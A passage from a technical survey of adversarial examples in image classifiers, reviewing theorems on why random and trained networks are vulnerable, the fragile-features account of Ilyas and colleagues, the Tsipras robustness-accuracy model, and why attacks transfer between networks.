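Two details of the experiment also make it harder to attribute the trend to dimension. One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 × 224 before its main network processes it. Fooling the ordinary version of this design still took only about half as much distortion at 400 × 400 as at 256 × 256, although the main network's input had the same dimension in both cases. Adversarial training used at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every image size. If these were standard ℓ2 steps, no training perturbation was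 longer than 2, which makes the attack much weaker per value on a large image than on a small one. But the ordinary networks show the same downward trend, so weaker training attacks can't fully explain it.

### Targeted attacks in high dimension

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attacks that must produce a chosen label. They assume that every label occupies at least a fixed share V of the cube. An attacker who can change most inputs' labels within distance ε can then reach the chosen label within about

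ε + √(log(1/V)/π).

With V = 0.1, the extra term is 0.86 for any dimension d. If the allowed change per input value stays fixed, ε grows with √d, so the extra term for choosing the label shrinks toward zero relative to ε.

The assumption about V is hard to reconcile with the localisation test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But if real images occupy an exponentially small volume, a classifier can label them all correctly while giving some classes almost none of the cube.

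In the experiments, targeted attacks needed 3.5 to 3.8 times as much mean squared distortion as untargeted ones at 64 × 64, and 2.3 to 3.9 times as much at 400 × 400. The ratio fell on VegSeed and Food-30 but ended slightly higher on ResynthDB. The extra distortion, measured as total ℓ2 length, fell from about 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed and rose on the other two datasets. The results support the practical claim that choosing the label requires little extra distortion, but they don't closely follow the theorem.

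### Whether an attack finds the nearby error

Isoperimetric theorems prove that an error exists within some distance of an input, but they don't provide a way to find it. In the half-space example, the attacker has to move along the first coordinate, and a random step of length 2.33 typically moves an input only about 0.04 in that direction. The gradient would reveal the direction if the classifier's loss varied smoothly, but a classifier with the same errors could have a loss that changes only in steps, with zero gradient between them. Daniely (2025) notes in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that his proof provides no algorithm for finding the perturbation.

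*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general framework around the same distinction, separating the share of inputs that have an error within a given perturbation budget from the paths a particular attack takes to reach those errors. In this framework, gradient masking means that the attack follows a function poorly aligned with the true distance to the decision boundary.

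The framework also describes how the vulnerable share of inputs grows with the budget. Suppose the data lie on an m-dimensional manifold, and raising the budget from δ to δ + t makes new inputs vulnerable. Under regularity assumptions, the share of newly vulnerable inputs grows in proportion to t^((m − k)/β), where k is the number of directions along which the distance to the boundary stays constant and β describes how fast it rises in the other directions. In the ordinary case, k = m − 1 and β = 1, so the share grows in proportion to t. If the vulnerable inputs spread out from a single point, k = 0, and with β = 1 the share at first grows much more slowly, as t^m.

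Huang takes each input's distance to the boundary as given, so the theory doesn't show whether high dimension makes that distance small. It does show why robust accuracy at a single budget is an incomplete measure, because two classifiers with the same robust accuracy at δ can lose accuracy at very different rates just beyond it.

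## Proofs that random and trained networks are vulnerable

Researchers have proved that, in a network with random weights, a single gradient step is enough to find a nearby input that the network misclassifies. They have also proved that, for some small trained networks, the training method leads to a fragile solution even though there are robust networks that fit the same data.

### One gradient step on a random network

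Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output,

f(x) = (a_1ψ(w_1·x) + … + a_mψ(w_m·x)) / √m.

The label is the sign of f. The network is the random one from Deng and colleagues' theorem about PGD, with a general activation function ψ, such as ReLU, in place of softplus. The entries of w_r again have variance 1/d, and each a_r is now 1 or −1 because the formula divides by √m separately. The input has length √d, so its coordinates are typically of size 1 and each w_r·x is a standard normal variable.

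The proof has four steps.

1. The output is of order 1. The m terms have random signs, so their sum is of order √m, and the division by √m cancels this. For ReLU, the output has variance 1/2.
2. The length of the gradient is also of order 1. The gradient is the sum of the vectors a_rψ′(w_r·x)w_r divided by √m. Each w_r has a length of about 1, and for ReLU about half of the units are active, so the squared length is about 1/2.
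3. The gradient barely changes along a short step. For a smooth activation, moving a distance of 1 changes it by an amount of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.
4. The output therefore changes at an almost constant rate along the gradient. If the gradient varies by at most 10% on the way, the output changes by at least 90% of the predicted amount. A step of constant length is then enough to flip the sign.

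For a random ReLU network, the estimated distance to the boundary, |f|/‖∇f‖₂, behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Its median is 0.67, and it is below 1.96 for 95% of networks. When d = 3,072, the input has length 55, so the median distance is about 1.2% of the input's length.

The third step is the hardest to prove because the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the bound must hold for all short perturbations at once. Bubeck and colleagues cover the set of short perturbations with a fine grid, bound the change in the gradient at every grid point, and then bound how much the gradient can vary between neighbouring points.

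A ReLU network's gradient changes in jumps, but a typical perturbation of length 1 switches only about 0.6% of the units on or off when d = 3,072. Between neighbouring grid points, at most about 4d units switch, and their combined effect is small only if the network has many more than d units. The theorem for ReLU therefore requires the width to be at least of order d log² d and below roughly exp(d^0.24). For smooth activations, the only requirement on the width is that it grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

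These conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. The theorem does not specify its constants, but if they were all 1, the lower limit on the width of a ReLU network would exceed the upper limit until the input dimension d reached about 2.4 million. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has only about 150,000 values.

In experiments, the effect appears at much smaller d and width. Once both exceeded 50, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output in all 10,000 cases that Bubeck and colleagues tried. They allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which for a ReLU network means a length of about 14, twice that of an input with d = 50. The average step needed is more telling, because it stayed about the same as d grew and so shrank relative to the input. The same held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and width before every sign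 flipped.

For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker can step along a_1w_1 + … + a_mw_m, which is the same direction for every input, instead of using the gradient at x. The output changes by about 0.5 per unit of length along this direction, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so this universal perturbation has to be about 1.4 times as long.

Bubeck and colleagues show that a nonlinear network can be almost linear over the distance an attack covers, and they present this as confirmation of the linearity explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. But a random linear classifier has the same distribution of distances to its boundary as a random network. By the Gaussian inequality, no classifier that splits Gaussian inputs evenly between two labels can keep them further from its boundary, so a random network is about as robust as such a classifier can be. A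 random network's labels are also meaningless, so the result can't explain why a network that has learned to separate real classes remains fragile.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

Daniely and Shacham proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They showed that gradient descent with many small steps finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks of constant depth, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for two-layer networks of most widths, leaving a small gap where the width is close to the input dimension d.

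Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to many layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). Their result no longer requires the layers to narrow, and it holds if the depth is constant and no layer is exponentially wider than another.

That left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they aren't. Their theorem for two-layer networks has no upper limit on the width. It covers any continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows at most polynomially. They also extend the result to networks with more layers.

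Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu need this only along the gradient, the one direction the attacker uses. The analysis is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. But which units are active at x depends on the weights only through the products w_r·x. Once these products are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still independent random draws. Montanari and Wu use this independence to compute the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the gradient step.

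The general theorem shows that the probability of success approaches 1 but doesn't give a rate. A second theorem gives explicit probabilities for activations with a bounded slope. Success also depends on the scale of the input. For example, if the activation is max(0, t − 1) and the input is much shorter than √d, every w_r·x is far below 1, so all the units are off and a small perturbation doesn't change the output.

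Daniely uses a different kind of proof for random convolutional networks of constant depth. The input is a list of positions, each with d channels, and Daniely applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights, which doesn't change their distribution. Studying a fixed input under random networks is therefore equivalent to studying random rotations of that input under one network.

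For activations with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), reversing the input reverses the output's sign, so each sign occurs for half of the rotations. An isoperimetric inequality for the set of rotations then implies that almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. For these activations, only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any weights, including trained ones, as long as those weights are independent of the first layer and the later activations have the same symmetry.

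The guarantee is loose at ordinary input sizes. In a fully connected network with d = 3,072, a perturbation of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length flips the sign with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32). A probability of 99% requires τ to be about 13, which allows perturbations of up to 23% of the input's length. In a convolutional network, d counts only the channels at one position. A colour image has three, so the bound is useless unless the first layer treats whole patches as positions. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, for example, d is 768.

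### What gradient flow converges to

Training changes the weights, so proofs about fully random networks don't apply to trained ones. To analyse those, researchers have used known results about the implicit bias of training, which is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with biases,

N(x) = the sum over j of v_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

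and labels y of 1 or −1. The margin here is yN(x). The network trains on a logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write θ for the list of all its parameters.

Doubling every parameter multiplies the network's output by 4 but doesn't change any predicted label. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss can therefore keep falling as the weights grow, and it never reaches a minimum. The weights grow without limit, but their direction θ/‖θ‖₂ converges, and the direction alone determines the predicted labels.

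Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) identified the limiting direction. If the training loss ever falls low enough to guarantee that every example is correct, the direction converges to that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a stationary point does when there are no constraints. It may not even be a local minimum.

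Minimising the weights for a fixed margin is equivalent to maximising the margin for weights of a fixed size, so people call this bias margin maximisation. It helps robustness for a linear classifier w·x, because an example with margin 1 is at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, and the smallest weights give the greatest distance. For a two-layer network, the size of the parameters doesn't determine the distance in the same way.

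### Two networks that fit the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that the two goals can conflict. It compares what a network could achieve with what training produces, using a training set of n examples of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different examples, so p = 0 if they are all orthogonal.

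- If p ≤ cd for a constant c below 1, some two-layer ReLU network with n hidden units fits the data and tolerates every perturbation of length up to (1 − c)√d/4 around each training example.
- If n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples, then in every network at a KKT point, a perturbation of length of order √(d/n) flips the label of every training example.

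The second result holds for any width and any starting weights. The perturbation is a multiple of y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n, subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. It depends only on the training data, so it is universal across examples and transfers between all two-layer networks that gradient flow might reach on those data.

An example with d orthogonal inputs shows why small weights can be harmful. Input x_j has the value √d in coordinate j and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs are in each class. Both networks in the table have one hidden unit per input, with v_j = y_j, and both give every training example a margin of exactly 1. The lengths in the table are for d = 3,072.

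| | Network with thresholds | Network without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w_j | 2x_j/d | x_j/d |
| Bias b_j | −1 | 0 |
| Other units at a training input | Far below their thresholds | Exactly at their thresholds |
| Perturbation needed | At least 27.7 | About 1.4 |

In the first network, a small perturbation affects only the unit for the input under attack. In the second, it can switch on all the units of the opposite class, and each contributes a little towards the wrong label. Margin maximisation favours the second network because the first needs large biases. With each network's two layers rescaled to minimise ‖θ‖₂², this quantity is about 55 times as large for the first network as for the second. The second network isn't exactly a KKT point, so the example illustrates this tendency but doesn't prove the theorem.

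The proof for actual KKT points relies on every hidden unit's weight vector being a combination of training inputs. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving a positive example in the direction opposite to y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n can't increase the input to any unit with a positive output weight, and it raises the input to units with negative output weights. Vardi and colleagues also show that every training example has a margin of exactly 1, so lowering a positive example's output by at least 2 takes it to −1 or below, which changes the predicted class.

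The limit on n is severe unless the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal. With d = 3,072, it allows 1,024 orthogonal examples but typically only about eight random ones, because random vectors of this length have inner products of around 55. Ordinary images are far from meeting the condition because their pixel values are never negative. Even two images of independent uniform noise have an inner product of about three quarters of the maximum. An extension of the theorem applies the condition only to the examples with the smallest margin, which allows a much larger training set, but it is hard to know in advance when those examples will meet the condition.

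Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on more data than the theorem allows, using random inputs of dimension d from 100 to 1,000 and up to n = d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the classification of every example within 10% of the margin, which was at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the theorem's limit on n is needed only for the proof. But the labels were random too, so the networks could only memorise them. For the largest datasets, the networks also had fewer units than examples, so the paper's existence theorem no longer guarantees a robust network of that width.

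### Why averaging over clusters makes a network fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for attacks on test data, which matter more than attacks on training examples. The data fall into k clusters, each with a single label, a mean of length √d and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The means must be nearly orthogonal, but examples within a cluster can be arbitrarily similar, so the training set can be much larger than d.

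With at least k(ln d)² training examples, a network at a KKT point classifies new examples correctly with high probability, even if it has far more parameters than examples. The implicit bias that produces this accuracy also allows a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) to change the classification of almost every new example, provided that each class has a fixed share of the clusters. A different two-layer network classifies the same data correctly and tolerates perturbations of length up to √d/8.

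The explanation lies in how a network combines the clusters. Take d = 100 and put the mean of cluster j at 10 in coordinate j and zero elsewhere, with no noise. One possible classifier adds up the evidence for all clusters in a single linear score,

s(x) = (y_1x_1 + … + y_kx_k)/10,

which is 1 or −1 at each mean. Suppose there are 100 clusters and the attacker starts from the mean of a positive one. Changing every coordinate by 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 100 × 0.1/10 = 1, which brings it to the boundary. The length of this perturbation is only 1, while the closest two means are 14 apart.

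The robust network gives each cluster its own unit, max(0, 0.4x_j − 2), which outputs zero unless coordinate j exceeds 5. Changing each coordinate by 0.1 can lower the active unit's output only from 2 to 1.96, and it leaves the other units at zero. An attacker would have to lower the original coordinate from 10 to 5 to bring the active unit's output to zero.

| Clusters | Distance to the boundary, single score | Distance at which the correct unit switches off |
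|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers call the first behaviour feature averaging. The classifier responds to a combination of all the clusters' features, so an attacker can use directions unrelated to the cluster under attack. Sensitivity to those directions doesn't reduce accuracy on natural examples, which have almost no component in them. Frei and colleagues prove that KKT networks, although nonlinear, behave similarly and remain sensitive to all k directions at once.

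When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same data also labels new examples correctly, but flipping its label takes a larger perturbation, of order √d. The network's vulnerability therefore comes from the solution that training selects, and adding hidden units doesn't remove it.

The theorem allows data closer to practice than the orthogonal training sets of Vardi and colleagues, but its assumptions still hold only in very high dimensions. With σ = 1 and orthogonal means, even two clusters require d of about 1.4 million. If each cluster has a radius of about 1, d = 3,072 allows nine clusters. Then √(d/k) is 18.5, which is more than the 6.9 that the robust network provably tolerates, so the two bounds don't prove a gap in robustness between the networks at this size. The calculation with a single score suggests, however, that a gap can appear with as few as five clusters.

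### Activations that favour robust solutions

Changing the activation can change which solutions training tends to find. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) describes a theorem by Min and Vidal (2025) about shallow networks trained on clusters with orthonormal means. With polynomial ReLU activations, which raise the output of ReLU to a power, gradient flow finds a classifier that tolerates perturbations of constant length. The means are only √2 apart, so the length that any classifier can tolerate is also bounded by a constant.

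The example with 100 clusters shows how raising each unit's output to a power can make a network more robust. Suppose each cluster has a unit with no threshold and output max(0, x_j/10), and the score is the sum of the 50 positive units' outputs minus the sum of the 50 negative units' outputs. Changing every coordinate by 0.1 can then lower the score of a positive cluster's mean from 1 to 0.49. If the units square their outputs, the same change lowers the score only to 0.975, because each negative unit contributes just 0.0001.

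The shortest successful perturbation has length 1.4 with plain ReLU and 7.07 with squared outputs. The second length is the best possible because it is half the distance between two means. Squaring suppresses weak responses, like a threshold, but without the large biases that margin maximisation avoids. This comparison assumes that each unit already responds to one cluster. Min and Vidal proved that training finds a robust classifier in their setting.

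### Random weights that training leaves behind

A network can also remain vulnerable because training leaves part of its weights unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data confined to a subspace, a simple version of the idea that images lie on a thin manifold.

Networks trained by gradient descent on data in a subspace are plausible targets because training leaves part of their weights random. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's weights w_j is always a linear combination of training inputs. If every input lies in a subspace, so does every update, and the part of w_j perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on the network's output on training images, but it can affect the output once an attacker moves an image off the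 subspace.

Suppose the data occupy a 100-dimensional subspace of 3,072 dimensions. The remaining directions contain about 97% of the squared length of the initial weights. If half of the units are active and the second layer has kept its initial size, the output's gradient in those directions has length about 0.7, as in an untrained network. Even if training has raised the output to 5, a step of length about 7 perpendicular to the subspace, or 13% of the length of an input, would cancel it to first order.

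Vardi and colleagues found a different weakness. Their perturbation is a combination of training inputs, so it stays within the subspace. The leftover weights matter less as training continues, because the weights within the subspace keep growing and the leftover ones don't. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights shrink the leftover weights directly, much as regularisation reduced the tilt in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. The argument applies to plain gradient descent, but optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately can move the weights out of the subspace.

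### How slowly training approaches its limit

The theorems about trained networks assume conditions very different from those in practice. They cover networks with one hidden layer, two classes and ℓ2 perturbations, whereas practical image classifiers have many layers, often with convolutions and normalisation. They also require the data to be nearly orthogonal or to fall into nearly orthogonal clusters. The results based on KKT points describe the direction the weights approach as training time goes to infinity, but real networks are trained for a finite time.

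Smorodinsky and colleagues show how much time can matter, using perhaps the smallest possible example. The training set has two points on a line, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. The network has two ReLU units,

N(x) = max(0, w_1x + b_1) − max(0, w_2x + b_2).

The best boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from each point. In this case gradient flow converges to it, and so does gradient descent with a fixed step size. But for almost every starting point where the loss is already low enough that the classifier gets both examples right, the boundary's distance from zero after t steps of gradient descent shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

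Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary lies at

x = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like ln(ηt), because the updates shrink exponentially as the margins grow. If the numerator is 1, bringing the boundary within 0.1 of zero takes about e^10/η steps, or 440,000 for η = 0.05. Bringing it within 0.01 takes about e^100/η steps, which is more than 10^43.

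Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true only for the last part of the approach. In the same example, the network has 90% of the best possible robustness after 440,000 steps. They also ran 10,000 trials from a standard random initialisation, of which 2,368 learned to classify both points. By their formula, the numerator ends above 1 in about 10% of the successful runs, with a median of about 0.38. Their explicit bound for finite times guarantees an error of only about 0.024 when it first applies, and less after that.

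They expect larger networks to be at least as slow, but prove nothing about them. The weights also grow logarithmically under gradient flow, so the slowness doesn't come from taking finite steps. Increasing the step size as the loss falls can help. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations until the loss was below 10^−30.

Slow convergence affects the negative results too. If a network's weights are still far from their limiting direction when training stops, a proof that the limit is fragile doesn't show that the trained network is fragile. The experiments with random data come close to the limit only because training continues far past the point where it would ordinarily stop.

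## Fragile features, accuracy and the transfer of attacks

The theorems about trained networks trace the networks' fragility to the training method. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start with the data instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that images contain patterns that are invisible to people but predict the correct label well, even on new images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks come to rely on these patterns as well as on visible ones such as ears and tails. An attacker can reverse the invisible patterns with a tiny change to the image.

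For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful non-robust feature has a positive average on natural images, but an attacker can make that average negative.

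Gabriel Goh pointed out a loophole in this definition. The sum of a visible pattern and a meaningless one fits the definition, because the visible part predicts the label and an attacker can reverse the sum through the meaningless part. To show that fragile patterns are informative in themselves, an experiment has to remove the contribution of visible patterns.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 as follows.

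1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one in the list.
3. Run targeted PGD for 100 steps within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns the image to the target class. Spread evenly, this budget changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.
4. Give the altered image the target class as its new label.
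5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Nearly all the training images now look mislabelled to a person. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the original test set. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
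|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Suppose the fixed rule relabels dogs as frogs. A network that learned only from the visible content would label every dog in the test set as a frog and score close to zero, while guessing would score 10%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations. When the attack pushed dog images towards "frog", it added patterns that also occur in natural photographs of frogs, and the new network used them to recognise real frogs.

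With random targets, the perturbation might also slightly strengthen the visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh measured this leakage and found it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible content of the original class should outweigh any leakage.

The result is also evidence that overfitting does not fully explain adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a classifier's decision boundary tilts when it fits the last few training images. If perturbations exploited only this tilt, a new network trained on the perturbed images would not learn to classify new images.

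The finding has held up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that sceptical researchers who responded in the journal *Distill* replicated and extended it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how patterns can be both informative and fragile. The model has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The feature x_1 equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

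If d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label with probability Φ(0.054), or 52.2%. The average of all d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(3), or 99.87%.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, about 0.108, can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. This changes the features' means from ηy to −ηy, which are the means they would have if the example belonged to the other class. The shift is only about a ninth of each feature's standard deviation and is too small to change the sign of x_1.

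| Classifier | Accuracy on natural examples | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x_1 | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of one weak feature | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Sign of the average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The model also reproduces the relabelling experiment. Suppose we shift the weak features of every example towards the opposite class and relabel the example as that class. In the new training set, x_1 disagrees with the label 95% of the time, while the weak features agree with it on average. The best classifier for these data relies on the average of the weak features and counts x_1 as evidence for the opposite class. On natural examples, x_1 therefore usually counts towards the wrong class, but the average usually outweighs it, and the classifier is right 99.4% of the time.

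### What the theorem proves and assumes

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust in this model. A classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof compares examples in which x_1 and the weak features point to different classes. This happens in 5% of natural examples, where x_1 is wrong, and in 95% of attacked examples, where x_1 is right. The classifier can't tell these natural and attacked examples apart, because an attacked example of one class with a correct x_1 has the same distribution as a natural example of the other class with a misleading x_1. If the classifier follows x_1 in a share q of these conflicts, it misclassifies 0.05q of the natural examples and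 correctly classifies 0.95q of the attacked ones. Each percentage point of natural error therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Errors on examples where all the features agree add far less.

More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every classifier, but the training objective does matter. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. If it is trained on the worst-case loss instead, it ignores the weak features, and its accuracy and robust accuracy both equal p.

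The theorem depends on two assumptions about the data. The reliable feature must be imperfect, because with p = 1 a classifier that used only x_1 would be perfectly accurate and robust. All the remaining information must also lie in features that the attacker's budget can reverse. If the budget were only η/2, the averaging classifier would still be right 93.3% of the time.

It isn't clear whether photographs meet these assumptions. People recognise objects without the fragile patterns, which suggests that the visible features are nearly sufficient. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use patterns that people ignore. The theorem holds even when examples from opposite classes are far apart, so the wide gaps between classes in real image datasets don't settle the question. In the model, two random examples from opposite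 classes typically differ by about 5 in at least one weak feature, many times the attacker's budget. The theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers could have other causes.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". He constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network can't learn to classify from them. Crawford and colleagues repeated his experiment with an attack that raises the probability of the target class on one network while keeping the predictions of a group of others at the original label. Training on the relabelled examples gave a test accuracy of 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

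Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful fragile features are one source of vulnerability. How often ordinary attacks rely on these features is an open question. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how far the copies' average output moved and divided this by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, while a value near 0 indicates a weakness of one particular network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

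The table gives the share of successful attacks with values below 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The attack is targeted PGD with 100 steps under an ℓ∞ budget.

| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: share of bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
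| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network also changes the copies' outputs. The high share of bugs at small budgets is less certain, because the measure uses probabilities, which hardly change while a network is confident. Suppose the copies put "cat" 10 logits ahead of "dog", and an attack narrows the gap to 6 through features that all the networks share. The probability of "cat" falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%, and the measure is about 0.03, so the attack counts as a bug. The measure can also make the opposite error, because a flaw common to all copies of one architecture would count as a feature of the data.

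Two further experiments support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the examples built to fool one network returned to the original image's label.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the shared features as fragile as before. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to alter them stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

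### Whether the features are useful elsewhere

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should remain useful when networks learn in other ways, and questions whether fragile features do.

The same paper also questions whether robust features are enough for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust" training set by altering each image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a second image, then giving it the second image's label. Ordinary training on this set gave 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues' replication found a wider gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy of 2.0% after training on the robust set and 61.6% after adversarial training.

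Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up less than 10% of the successful attacks at that budget, too few to explain this gap. They conclude that the new network had rebuilt fragile features from the supposedly robust images. A training set limits which patterns a network can learn, but it doesn't determine which functions of those patterns the network computes.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On the tissue slides, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over classes, against 11% for guessing. On the X-rays for detecting pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. Useful fragile features therefore occur in medical images as well as in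 everyday photographs.

But these features often stopped working when image quality changed. Networks that had learned only from the relabelled images did little better than chance on test images with added noise, blur, compression and similar corruptions, except on the pneumonia X-rays. Ordinary networks also did worse on corrupted images. On the tissue slides, one scored 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network scored 45.78%. So the fragile features carry real information about images from the same source, but a classifier that relies on them may fail on images from another scanner. The study didn't test a change of scanner directly, because it used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

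### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers if a perturbation computed on one network also fools another. If attacks work by changing fragile features, they should transfer, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, any two accurate classifiers must rely on the weak features, so shifting all of those features fools both.

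To test the prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50 and fixed targets. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on the original test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what one would expect if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's features, although five architectures is a small sample. Nakkiran's examples also fit the prediction, since their perturbations were built not to transfer and networks trained on them learned nothing useful for the original test set.

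There is also direct evidence that networks share vulnerable directions. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose combinations all fool a network. Ilyas and colleagues summarise the work as finding that the sets for different networks overlapped significantly, and they suggest that the overlap consists of fragile features that both networks use.

The feature account doesn't explain as well why some attacks fail to transfer. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network at 8/255 also changed the other copies' output, but most of those at 1/255 barely changed it. Bugs may explain some of the failures. Networks might also use the same features but arrange them differently inside.

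### Features that overlap inside the network

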